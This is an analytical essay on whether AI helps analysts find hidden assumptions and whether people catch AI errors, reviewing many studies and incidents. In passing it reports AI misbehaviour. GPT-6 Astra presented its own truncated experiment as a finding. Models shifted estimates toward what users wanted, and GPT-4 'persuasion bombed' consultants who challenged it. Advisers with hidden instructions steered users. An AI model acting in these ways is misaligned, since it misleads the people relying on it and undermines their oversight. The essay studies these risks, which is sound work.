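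The results differed by type of case, which the average doesn't show but which matters for strategic analysis. With the techniques, 12 of the 15 models improved on accident investigations and 11 on financial analysis, while 13 did worse on biomedical research. The biomedical cases required a single hypothesis, while the accident and financial cases required several. Techniques that generate alternatives may be more useful when the answer can include several hypotheses. The magnet question is closer to the financial cases.

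Zhong and colleagues also noticed that some models generated several plausible explanations and then dropped most of them from the final answer. In the magnet case, a model could identify the dependence on foreign refiners at an early step and then leave it out of the summary. The ministry should therefore keep the intermediate lists.

The reliability of the scores depends on the judge model. Human experts made 1,500 comparisons in three of the six fields, and their overall ranking of the models was nearly identical to the judge's. Agreement was much weaker for biomedical research. A second judge model agreed with the first in only about two thirds of individual comparisons, so the rankings are more reliable than any single decision. The benchmark measures how good a hypothesis looks given the facts, not whether it was correct. Hypotheses drawn from the finished documents, whose writers knew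 how each case had turned out, ranked behind those of the three best models.

### The link between evidence and claim

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that shows an analyst which premises a conclusion rests on, which a ranking of hypotheses does not do. The software divides documents into the parts of an argument identified by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The grounds are the evidence for a claim, and the warrant is the rule that makes that evidence relevant. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier limits the claim, and a rebuttal states when the claim may not hold. Writers often leave out the warrant, so a hidden assumption is most likely to be there. An AI model can propose a missing part, but the part enters the working argument only when a person accepts it.

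In a demonstration, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The software finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour and four against in six papers. When the researcher sorts the evidence by source, twelve of the sixteen turn out to come from studies of mice. Those twelve support the claim only if success in mice predicts success in people. This assumption does not appear in any of the papers, so the software marks it as inferred. In the one large clinical trial among the papers, tumours shrank in 27.7 per cent of patients who received the drug with an existing treatment and in 36.0 per cent of those who received the existing treatment alone.

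Vink and colleagues also used the software on the real version of the magnet question. They gave it five public assessments of the American supply chain, from bodies including the US Geological Survey and RAND, and two opposite claims, that the United States can close the gap within five years and that it cannot. The matrix supported neither claim, because most of the evidence described conditions that both sides accept, such as reliance on China and limited refining capacity. Neither a present weakness nor a list of possible remedies shows whether anyone can close the gap in time. From the matrix and the underlying sources, the analyst concluded that the answer depended on how fast the United States or its allies could expand processing and magnet production. The analyst listed milestones in that expansion as the things to watch, and recorded stockpiling as a temporary measure.

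The software arranged the evidence so that the gap was visible, but a person recognised its importance. The developers also wrote the scenario, so it shows what the software can do in favourable conditions but not how often analysts would succeed with it.

They then showed it to four professionals who worked outside intelligence: a data analyst at a consultancy, a start-up executive, an attorney and an immunologist. Each spent about an hour answering questions about their work and taking part in a guided demonstration. The participants recognised their own reasoning in the structure and liked being able to trace a claim to its source. But they pointed out that two items in the same role can deserve different weight. The attorney would put a Supreme Court ruling above any number of lower ones, and the consultant worried about combining text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019. In the magnet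 case, a company's press release and an audited construction report might both appear as evidence that a plant will open on time, although the audited report should count for more.

The consultant also objected that their understanding of the documents came from sorting through them, and that handing over this work meant losing some control. If this is common, an analyst who receives a finished table of assumptions may be less able to tell which ones are wrong than an analyst who wrote the table. The sessions could not test this because nobody did the same task both with and without the software.

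### From a list to the premise that matters

Eight premises are too many for a minister to consider, and they are not equally important. A premise deserves attention if its failure is plausible and would reverse the judgement, and if somebody could detect the failure or act on it in time.

The draft's margin is 1,000 tonnes, so the judgement fails if the new plants produce 11 per cent less than their owners announced, or if demand grows by more than 10 per cent over the period, which is only 1.9 per cent a year. Either could easily happen. But a delay at one plant would reduce only that plant's output, whereas the loss of refined material could stop all of them at once. The ministry can also reduce that risk by signing contracts with other refiners before the plants open. Supply of refined material, which the draft never mentions, is therefore probably the premise to put in front of the minister.

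A long list of premises can also make a conclusion doubtful even when each premise looks strong. Suppose that each of the six unstated premises has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding and that the judgement needs them all. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, which is below the 55 per cent that American intelligence analysts need before they may write "probably". The figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not really independent. A foreign price cut, for example, would threaten both the plants' profits and their construction schedules.

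A model can do these sums once it has the numbers. It is harder to judge how likely a foreign government is to restrict exports, or to notice that one line in the table matters more than the rest. Research tasks require similar judgement, and current models are weaker at it than at producing material. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model choose between its own list of assumptions and an analyst's.

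An earlier round of the project shows how a model can rely on a hidden assumption. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round as six models working on 11 tasks. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. This conclusion depended on the unstated assumption that a model that gives no answer cannot answer, which GPT-6 Astra could have disproved by rerunning the experiment with a higher limit.

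Other research has found the same gap between producing and choosing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that people had recently found, and the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that method's improvement. None of these studies had a model rank the assumptions behind a strategic judgement, which may be easier than inventing a new method. But they suggest that a ministry should expect more help with producing the table than with deciding which line to read first.

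### When the request contains the answer

Analysts usually have a preferred conclusion when they approach a model. The ministry may have already promised the plants, and its staff may ask for help showing that the plan will work. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) measured how such a request changes a model's conclusions. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged, so they knew the mergers' true effect. The mergers eventually raised prices by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and had no effect on prices in the other three.

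Fourteen models received the data with one of three requests: to determine whether mergers raise prices, to show that they do, or to show that they do not. A second dataset had the same structure but covered shops instead of hospitals. The four Google models answered each combination of request and dataset 15 times, and the other ten models answered each 30 times, for a total of 2,160 responses.

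The more accurate models were often less stable. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the best when the request was neutral, but all four estimated much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show that there were none. Requests for a positive result generally raised the best models' estimates. The overall pattern was similar for the shops.

Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable analyst sees a larger number of defensible ways to do the calculation, and so has more chances to choose one that pleases the user. A capable model may also be better at guessing what the user wants. The opposite was plausible beforehand, since a model skilled at separating signal from noise might have been better at ignoring the hint.

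One objection is that someone who says "I want to show" has asked for an advocate and should expect one. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present its findings charitably but should not change its estimate. Their reply is persuasive for a merger study, where the data did not change, but less clearly so for a magnet forecast, where no dataset determines the answer and a red team may need a one-sided case.

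The evidence linking accuracy to instability is also weaker than the evidence for the shifts themselves. The stability score is the proportion by which an estimate falls under negative pressure, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score. Fourteen models from four companies cannot show whether capability or newer training methods caused the instability. All fourteen are also older than the best models in Hong's study, and those newer models may behave differently.

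The result is a problem for the techniques themselves, because a premortem tells the model what to conclude. If told that the magnet plan failed, the model will explain the failure fluently whether the plan is good or bad. The explanation may contain a premise worth checking, but the model's ability to produce it is not evidence against the plan. The ministry could also ask for an equally detailed account of success and make the neutral request, each in a separate conversation. If refined material is the deciding condition in all three answers, the model at least did not invent it to suit the question. Allen and Peterson recommend a similar comparison of neutral, confirming and disconfirming requests. The premise could still be wrong, since the same model could make the same mistake three times.

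### Why a strategic assumption has no proof checker

AI systems now solve very hard open problems in mathematics, yet they struggle to say which premise of a magnet forecast is weak. Part of the reason is that a computer can check a mathematical proof. In a language such as Lean, the writer states the definitions and premises, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from them, so it rejects a proof that relies on an unstated premise. A model can therefore try thousands of arguments and keep one that passes.

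A program could check the ministry's logic in the same way, but only after someone wrote down everything the conclusion needs, which is the task the ministry wanted help with. The program would then confirm that enough refined material, finished plants and steady demand would close the gap, but it could not establish whether another country will sell the material. Even in mathematics, the program cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the question people meant to ask. The ministry has the same problem with the phrase "close the gap", which could mean enough tonnes in total or enough of the particular magnets that motors and missiles need.

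Waiting to see whether a plan works is a poor substitute for examining its assumptions. The result is known only after five years, when the money has been spent, and one outcome reveals little about whether a probability estimate was sound. Suppose one analyst gave the plan a 60 per cent chance of success, another gave it 30, and it succeeds. If the two seemed equally credible beforehand, the odds are now two to one in favour of the more optimistic analyst, which is hardly enough to decide whose methods to adopt. Old assessments give quicker feedback because their outcomes are already known. But a model may identify the fatal assumption in an old plan because its training data described the failure.

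Staff can check some parts of the table earlier. They can verify the announced capacity this week and look for contracts with refiners in year three. Even this record is hard to score if the warning works. If the minister reads the line about refined material and signs the contracts, the plants get their supply, and the assumption the model flagged as fragile turns out to be true.

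## Do people who rely on AI catch more errors or fewer?

A model's list of doubtful premises is useful only if the reader can tell which of them really are doubtful. Experiments on AI advice usually report how often people with AI reach the correct answer. This rate can rise even while people get worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, because most of the improvement comes from cases where the AI is right.

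Suppose a ministry's staff screen 100 applications for export loans. Working alone, they decide 70 correctly. They then receive recommendations from a model that is right about 85 of them. They accept 82 of the correct recommendations and reject 3 of the 15 wrong ones, so they now decide 85 applications correctly. But on the 15 applications the model got wrong, they were right about 8 when working alone and are now right about only 3. The staff corrected three of the model's mistakes and added three of their own, so accepting every recommendation would also have produced 85 correct decisions.

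For yes-or-no decisions, the accuracy of people who receive a recommendation on every case is

a·k + (1 − a)·c,

where a is the AI's accuracy, k is the share of its correct recommendations that people keep, and c is the share of its wrong recommendations that they correct. In the example, a is 0.85, k is about 0.96 and c is 0.2. A productive override is a correction of this kind, in which a person spots a flawed recommendation and does not follow it. An organisation that keeps people in charge as a safeguard is relying on c, and the average can hide a low one.

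### What written reasons do to checking

Many organisations ask for AI systems that explain their output, expecting reviewers to find flaws in the reasoning. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They used submissions to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a contest run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises. In the first round, evaluators decide whether each proposal meets a minimum standard, using some criteria that are factual and some that call for personal judgement.

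The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals. They made some decisions without AI. For others, they saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, either alone or with a written rationale. Each evaluator worked under two of these three conditions, chosen at random. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier version of the study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, counts 72 of the evaluators as experts and 156 as community screeners.

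According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which summarises the newest version of the research, evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75 per cent of the time, while those who had not seen it reached the same decision 54 per cent of the time. The earlier version found that people with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The AI's written reasons made no difference when it recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds, but on matters of judgement people followed it 12 points more often if it gave reasons. The experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

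The researchers assessed the quality of the decisions by comparing them with the views of four human experts. Their conclusion changed between versions of the paper, but in both versions, adding reasons to the AI's recommendations did not help. According to the 2025 abstract, both AI groups outperformed people working alone, and the reasons increased compliance but not quality. According to the newest version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without reasons led to an improvement.

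In the newest version, Lane and colleagues attribute this to a loss of productive overrides, which they argue the narratives suppress "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The harm was greatest when the AI recommended rejection, and evaluators given written reasons turned down substantially more proposals that the four experts would have advanced. Lane and colleagues count these rejections as false negatives because the contest was meant to find good ideas, but they would be false alarms for a reviewer looking for flaws.

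Four experts' opinions are an imperfect standard, since nobody knows which of the rejected proposals would have succeeded. The experiment also used GPT-4, whose reasons may have been less accurate than a current model's. A better model's reasons could help reviewers more, but its mistakes could also be more convincing.

Whether an AI's reasons raise or lower the accuracy of final decisions depends partly on how good the AI is. Suppose that when the AI gives reasons, people keep 97 per cent of its correct recommendations instead of 90, but correct only 20 per cent of its wrong ones instead of 40. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, the accuracy of final decisions rises from 82.5 per cent to about 85.5. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, their accuracy falls from 75 per cent to about 74. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right about 74 per cent of the time. Even above that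 point, the organisation catches half as many of the AI's mistakes, which is a bad trade if those mistakes are the more serious ones.

Another set of experiments provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes work by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues. Participants caught 16.2 per cent of a model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5 per cent when it gave only its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 the researchers dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The gap may well be real, but confirming it would take a larger experiment.

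SmarterArticles concludes that explanations help or hurt depending on whether the reader can check them. This fits the difference between facts and matters of judgement in the MIT Solve contest. It also fits the earlier paper's mouse-tracking data, in which evaluators who clicked more while considering a rejection on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially when they were given written reasons. They may have clicked more because they already had doubts, so the data cannot show that the reasons helped them. But a reviewer can at least look something up when the reason is "the applicant has no pilot site" rather than "the idea lacks ambition".

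In January, Banal-Estañol (2026) registered a trial that could test this more directly, *Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators*. Some assessors of research proposals will see bullet points of evidence behind the AI's score, others will see arguments for it, and a control group will see neither.

### People also ignore good advice

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found what looks like the opposite problem. In an online experiment, people decided whether factual statements were true, with GPT-4o's probability estimates to help them. The estimates were calibrated, so about 90 per cent of the statements the AI rated 90 per cent likely to be true were true, and anyone who followed the AI on those statements would have been right about nine times in ten.

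The researchers measured the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of x. Someone who always follows the AI has a chance of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. When x was close to 0 or 1, people did significantly worse than that, so they must have been rejecting good advice. The August 2026 version of the paper attributes most of this to overconfidence. People gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own information.

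People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as critics of automation would expect, but this had little effect on the quality of their own judgements. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest along with its estimate, though leaving out the estimate made almost no difference. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and AI rather than having both work on the same one.

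Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. They based this estimate on the earlier participants' behaviour and did not rerun the experiment.

The same people can reject good advice, which lowers k in the formula, and accept bad advice, which lowers c. The loan staff in the example did some of each. An online fact-checker is unusually well placed to decide when to defer, because a database of statements with known answers shows how far to trust a rating of 90 per cent. Nobody has a comparable database of blockades for checking a model's 90 per cent estimate that escorts will succeed, so deferring to confident estimates would be much riskier in strategic analysis.

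*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

### Experience with AI and experience of the subject

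*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested who over-trusts AI in a security task. The participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge trusted it too much, which is known as automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the people who knew AI best.

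If the same curve holds in a defence ministry, a one-day introduction to AI could make some staff worse overseers by giving them confidence in the tool before they know how it fails. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' experience with AI rather than assigning it, so people who knew AI well may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, for whom misidentifying an aircraft had no consequences.

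Expertise in the subject seems to offer only limited protection against AI errors. The MIT Solve experts followed the AI as readily as the other evaluators. In an older study of 50 professionals who read mammograms, described in The Transmitter, the six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. The tool risked harming the best readers' performance most, because it could add little to their judgement but could still distract them from it.

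Reviewers also need a reason to keep looking for errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. If one report in ten contains a serious mistake, a careful reviewer finds one every couple of weeks. At one in 200, the reviewer may go a year without finding any, and a colleague who approves every report unread looks just as good. A bonus for each mistake found would have to be twenty times larger to pay for the same amount of checking. One remedy is to plant errors, which gives reviewers something to find and shows managers who is reading the reports.

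### When the AI is wrong every time

Some experiments test only whether people catch an AI's mistakes, by making all of its advice wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five of them, with 3,132 participants. The questions were difficult, and people could always decline to answer. According to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), access to AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44 per cent to 3 and accuracy from 27 per cent to 9, while confidence nearly doubled.

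The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong, so the fall in accuracy does not show how AI affects accuracy on ordinary questions. The disappearance of "I don't know" is more worrying for strategic analysis. An intelligence agency often serves a president best by admitting that it has no good evidence about what Beijing intends, and a fluent AI answer makes that admission less likely. Paying people with access to AI for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them consult it less and say "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

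People are also poor judges of whether an adviser has helped them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) covers an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 participants rated options for everyday financial and emotional decisions. Two of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, which raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 86.8 per cent of participants called one of these advisers helpful, and 78.9 per cent the other. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor measure of whether officials are catching bad advice.

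### Consultants and executives

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on strategists, in which 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did realistic work with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks about developing a new product, those with AI finished 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 per cent higher.

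The researchers had designed another task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants had to decide which of a clothing company's brands deserved investment. The spreadsheet seemed to contain the answer, but notes from interviews with company staff changed what the figures meant. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70 per cent of those given AI alone and 60 per cent of those also given a short training session on using it. On average, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to choose correctly. Graders gave the AI users' written recommendations higher marks, even when those users had chosen the wrong brand.

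The researchers chose this case for GPT-4's weakness, so the 19-point drop in accuracy can't be generalized to strategy work as a whole. The result is closer to a measure of c, the rate at which people correct a mistaken AI. Most consultants who used GPT-4 still reached the right answer, but a larger share of colleagues who had never seen its analysis did so. The GPT-4 users' better prose would also have made a mistake harder for a partner to spot.

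In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a later study of what happened when consultants tried to check GPT-4's work. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues analysed the conversations 72 BCG consultants had with the model while working on a clothing-brand problem. The logs contained 4,339 prompts, and in many exchanges the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions.

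When a consultant challenged its conclusion, GPT-4 typically argued for it further, first by adding statistics and supporting detail. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, praised the question and promised greater care, but kept the same recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". They advise people to check facts outside the chat and to use a separate model as a critic.

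The logs show clearly that asking GPT-4 to defend its answer was a poor test of the answer. They are weaker evidence that its persuasion caused consultants to accept mistakes, because no comparison group used a model that answered challenges neutrally. Consultants who had already settled on the wrong brand might have kept it anyway. Both BCG studies also used a 2023 model, and current models might get the clothing case right, so the 19-point loss is not a sound estimate for 2026. On harder problems, however, models still make mistakes that users cannot easily detect.

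In an experiment reported in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of Nvidia's share price and asked them to predict the price a month later. Some then discussed the question with peers, others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone made a second forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic, while the discussion groups became more cautious. The ChatGPT users also gave their forecasts to more decimal places, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, and their forecasts turned out to be worse.

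The accuracy result is weak evidence because the researchers scored everyone against one price on one date, so hundreds of forecasts amount to a single test of whether optimism was correct. If one group's average forecast is $150 and the other's is $140, the second group is closer when the shares end the month at $138, but the first is closer when they end at $155. Neither outcome would be much evidence of which group reasoned better. A fair test would need many companies over many months, including some months when prices rose sharply.

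The changes in the forecasts are better evidence because they do not depend on the final price. They suggest that executives who consult a chatbot may become more confident, while executives who talk to one another hear doubts. This matters for any board considering replacing a meeting with a chatbot.

### Do newer models defend their mistakes or give in?

GPT-4's resistance to the consultants' challenges is surprising, because models in other tests from the same period changed their answers too easily. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, asked ten models, including GPT-4, classification questions and then challenged their answers. On average, the models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by 17 per cent between the first answer and the last. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*,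 found that one early version of Claude wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user expressed doubt.

The type of task may explain the difference. In a classification question, the model can switch labels by changing one word. In a business case, it has already produced a page of analysis, and a request to justify that analysis encourages it to produce more. The consultants also often asked for clarification, whereas the classification tests more or less told the model it was wrong. A model whose answers tend to please the user might elaborate when asked to clarify and back down when told it is wrong.

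More capable models do not clearly avoid this problem. In Allen and Peterson's hospital study, several of the most accurate models shifted their estimates towards what the user wanted to show. They did so in response to the original request, so the study offers little evidence of how they would have behaved when challenged. Whether language models keep or abandon an answer under challenge is probably not fixed, since developers change how models handle disagreement from one release to the next.

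Challenging a model's answer helps an analyst detect errors only if the model retracts wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a model retracts 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 60 per cent of its right ones, and an analyst thinks a particular answer has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. By Bayes' rule, a retraction raises that chance only to 25 per cent. Challenging a model that never retracts anything gives the analyst no information. An agency could measure both retraction rates for its current model in an afternoon, using questions with known answers.

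Checking against the original documents is usually better than arguing. In Peh and colleagues' trials, a current model corrected every error when it had both a faulty draft and the draft's sources. A consultant who doubted the clothing recommendation could have read the interview notes, or given them to a fresh copy of the model and asked what they implied for each brand, without revealing which brand the first copy had chosen.

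### Fewer blunders, and someone else's choices

All these experiments involve answers that are right or wrong, or that experts at least judge to be so. A strategic assessment also involves many choices with several reasonable options, such as how to measure success or which years to compare. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts still make these choices when an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step work by itself, does the rest. The AI company tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

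Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to evaluate an invented farming cooperative's advisory service for its members. The practitioners analysed the data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and recommended either expanding the service or ending it. The analysis involved four choices, including the measure of productivity and the statistical method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip that the participants did not know about decided which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to argue honestly and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

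They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The coin flips had no statistically significant direct effect on the final recommendation. But in an exploratory analysis, the four assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent before it would expand the service, so a defensible change of method could move the estimate across that threshold.

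The same trial contains some of the strongest evidence that AI prevents errors. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had severe flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. A manager who counted mistakes would see an improvement, but would not see that a coin flip had settled most of the methodological choices, because none of those choices was a mistake.

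These choices resemble hidden assumptions, because a reader of the final report would see one measure of productivity and might never learn that another was available. The participants' own accounts would not have helped the reader much. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the AI agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar blind spot in a much older experiment, in which manipulated asking prices influenced estate agents' valuations as strongly as students'. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents largely denied it.

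The trial probably overstates the influence of an ordinary agent, since this one was instructed to favour a side. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, lists other limits that the researchers acknowledge. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, the participants were new to the subject of farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But an ordinary agent is not neutral either, since the agent chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs when the researchers assigned it no position.

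### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious remedy is to form a judgement before looking at the AI's. In Anthropic's trial, the agent stated its position before the participant did on 77 per cent of the decisions. Many participants probably had no view at that point, so the agent did not have to change their minds.

A prior opinion helped only a little. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The researchers did not assign anyone to decide first, so these figures cannot show exactly what a rule requiring people to do so would achieve. They do suggest that a passing opinion voiced to the agent mid-task is weak protection.

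Experiments that required people to decide first have had more encouraging results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people a nutrition task with an AI that was sometimes wrong. They compared ordinary explanations with three designs that made people think, one of which had them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Taken together, the three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. Participants liked these designs less, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought.

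*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays differently if they recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer.

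Deciding first seems to make people more independent without making them more discerning. It raises c, the share of the AI's mistakes that they correct, and may lower k, the share of its good advice that they keep. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants already gave their own information too much weight, which adds to this worry. They also estimated that an ideal method of combining people's judgements with the AI's would improve very little on letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about. Deciding first may therefore do more harm than good on questions that the AI answers well. It makes more sense for an assessment of Beijing's intentions, on which the AI has no record of accuracy and an independent view is valuable in itself.

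A person who overrides the AI may become less sure of the decision. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment with 440 participants in which conflicting advice, presented as coming from AI, lowered people's confidence, especially among those who rejected it. An analyst who correctly overrules a model might therefore argue the point timidly in the next meeting. A judgement written before the AI answered would at least show colleagues that the analyst had reached the view independently.

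An agency that records the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can later count how often people corrected the AI and how often they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Without the first answer, the agency can't tell whether people who agreed with the AI had reached the same answer on their own.

### Asking people to look for the assumption

Another remedy is to interrupt people with a question before they accept the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 participants, who reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. The five tasks included analysing reviews of a productivity app and tidying up a city council's minutes. The researchers put one error into each of three plans: a wrong step in one, a missing necessary step in another, and irrelevant steps in the third. The other two plans were sound.

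After giving a first opinion of each draft, some participants had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words. Others had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. Another group answered both questions, and a control group clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then gave a final opinion and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

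In the simple comparisons, people who answered the assumptions question gave the most accurate feedback and were the least likely to accept a faulty draft. They did significantly better on both measures than people who answered the what-if question, but not significantly better than the control group, which is the comparison an agency would care about. Answering both questions was no better than answering only the one about assumptions. The experiment therefore supports asking about assumptions rather than asking what if, but does not establish whether either question is better than none.

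A second analysis in the same paper appears to contradict even this. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it puts the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback at less than half the control group's (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The results for the tasks reverse as well. Feedback was less accurate on the drafts with errors in the unadjusted figures, but more accurate on them in the adjusted analysis. Every participant was meant to do all five tasks, so differences between people should not produce that change. The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round in the adjusted analysis. If so, that analysis would support asking the assumptions question over asking no question, but confirming this would require the researchers' data.

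The task was also easier than finding a hidden assumption in a strategic assessment, because GPT-4o had listed the possible assumptions and participants could recognise one without thinking of it themselves. An analyst who chooses from a model's list of premises about Taiwan's gas supply has the same advantage, as long as the list includes insurance.

Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, but those who answered it accepted the most faulty drafts, so staff feedback would be a poor basis for choosing between the two questions. An agency could instead test both questions and a plain button on different reviewers, using an old assessment with planted errors.

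## Who found the errors in official and consulting reports prepared with AI?

Most of the evidence about who catches errors in real reports comes from failures that became public, because nobody plants errors in those reports to see who catches them. In four recent cases, from Australia, Britain, South Africa and the United States, officials or consultants let errors through in work prepared with AI, and outsiders exposed them. In each case the organisation, its staff or an official inquiry has confirmed the use of AI.

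### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software behind penalties for welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist asked the department about sources in the report that did not seem to exist. In *Urgent response requested*, the department's deputy secretary, Rishniw (2025), forwarded the questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer that day. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media.

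The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited them on six pages, but she confirmed that neither existed. It also gave a false title to a real article by Terry Carney. The journalist added that Deloitte had cited this article to support a point about software design, although the article argued against overly strict conditions on welfare.

Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors got in in a letter to the finance department. The employment department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. But after finishing the review, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team gave the tools its full list of sources, but some citations still came back wrong. Reviewers probably don't expect formatting to introduce factual errors. Deloitte's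 reviewers corrected some of the errors and missed others.

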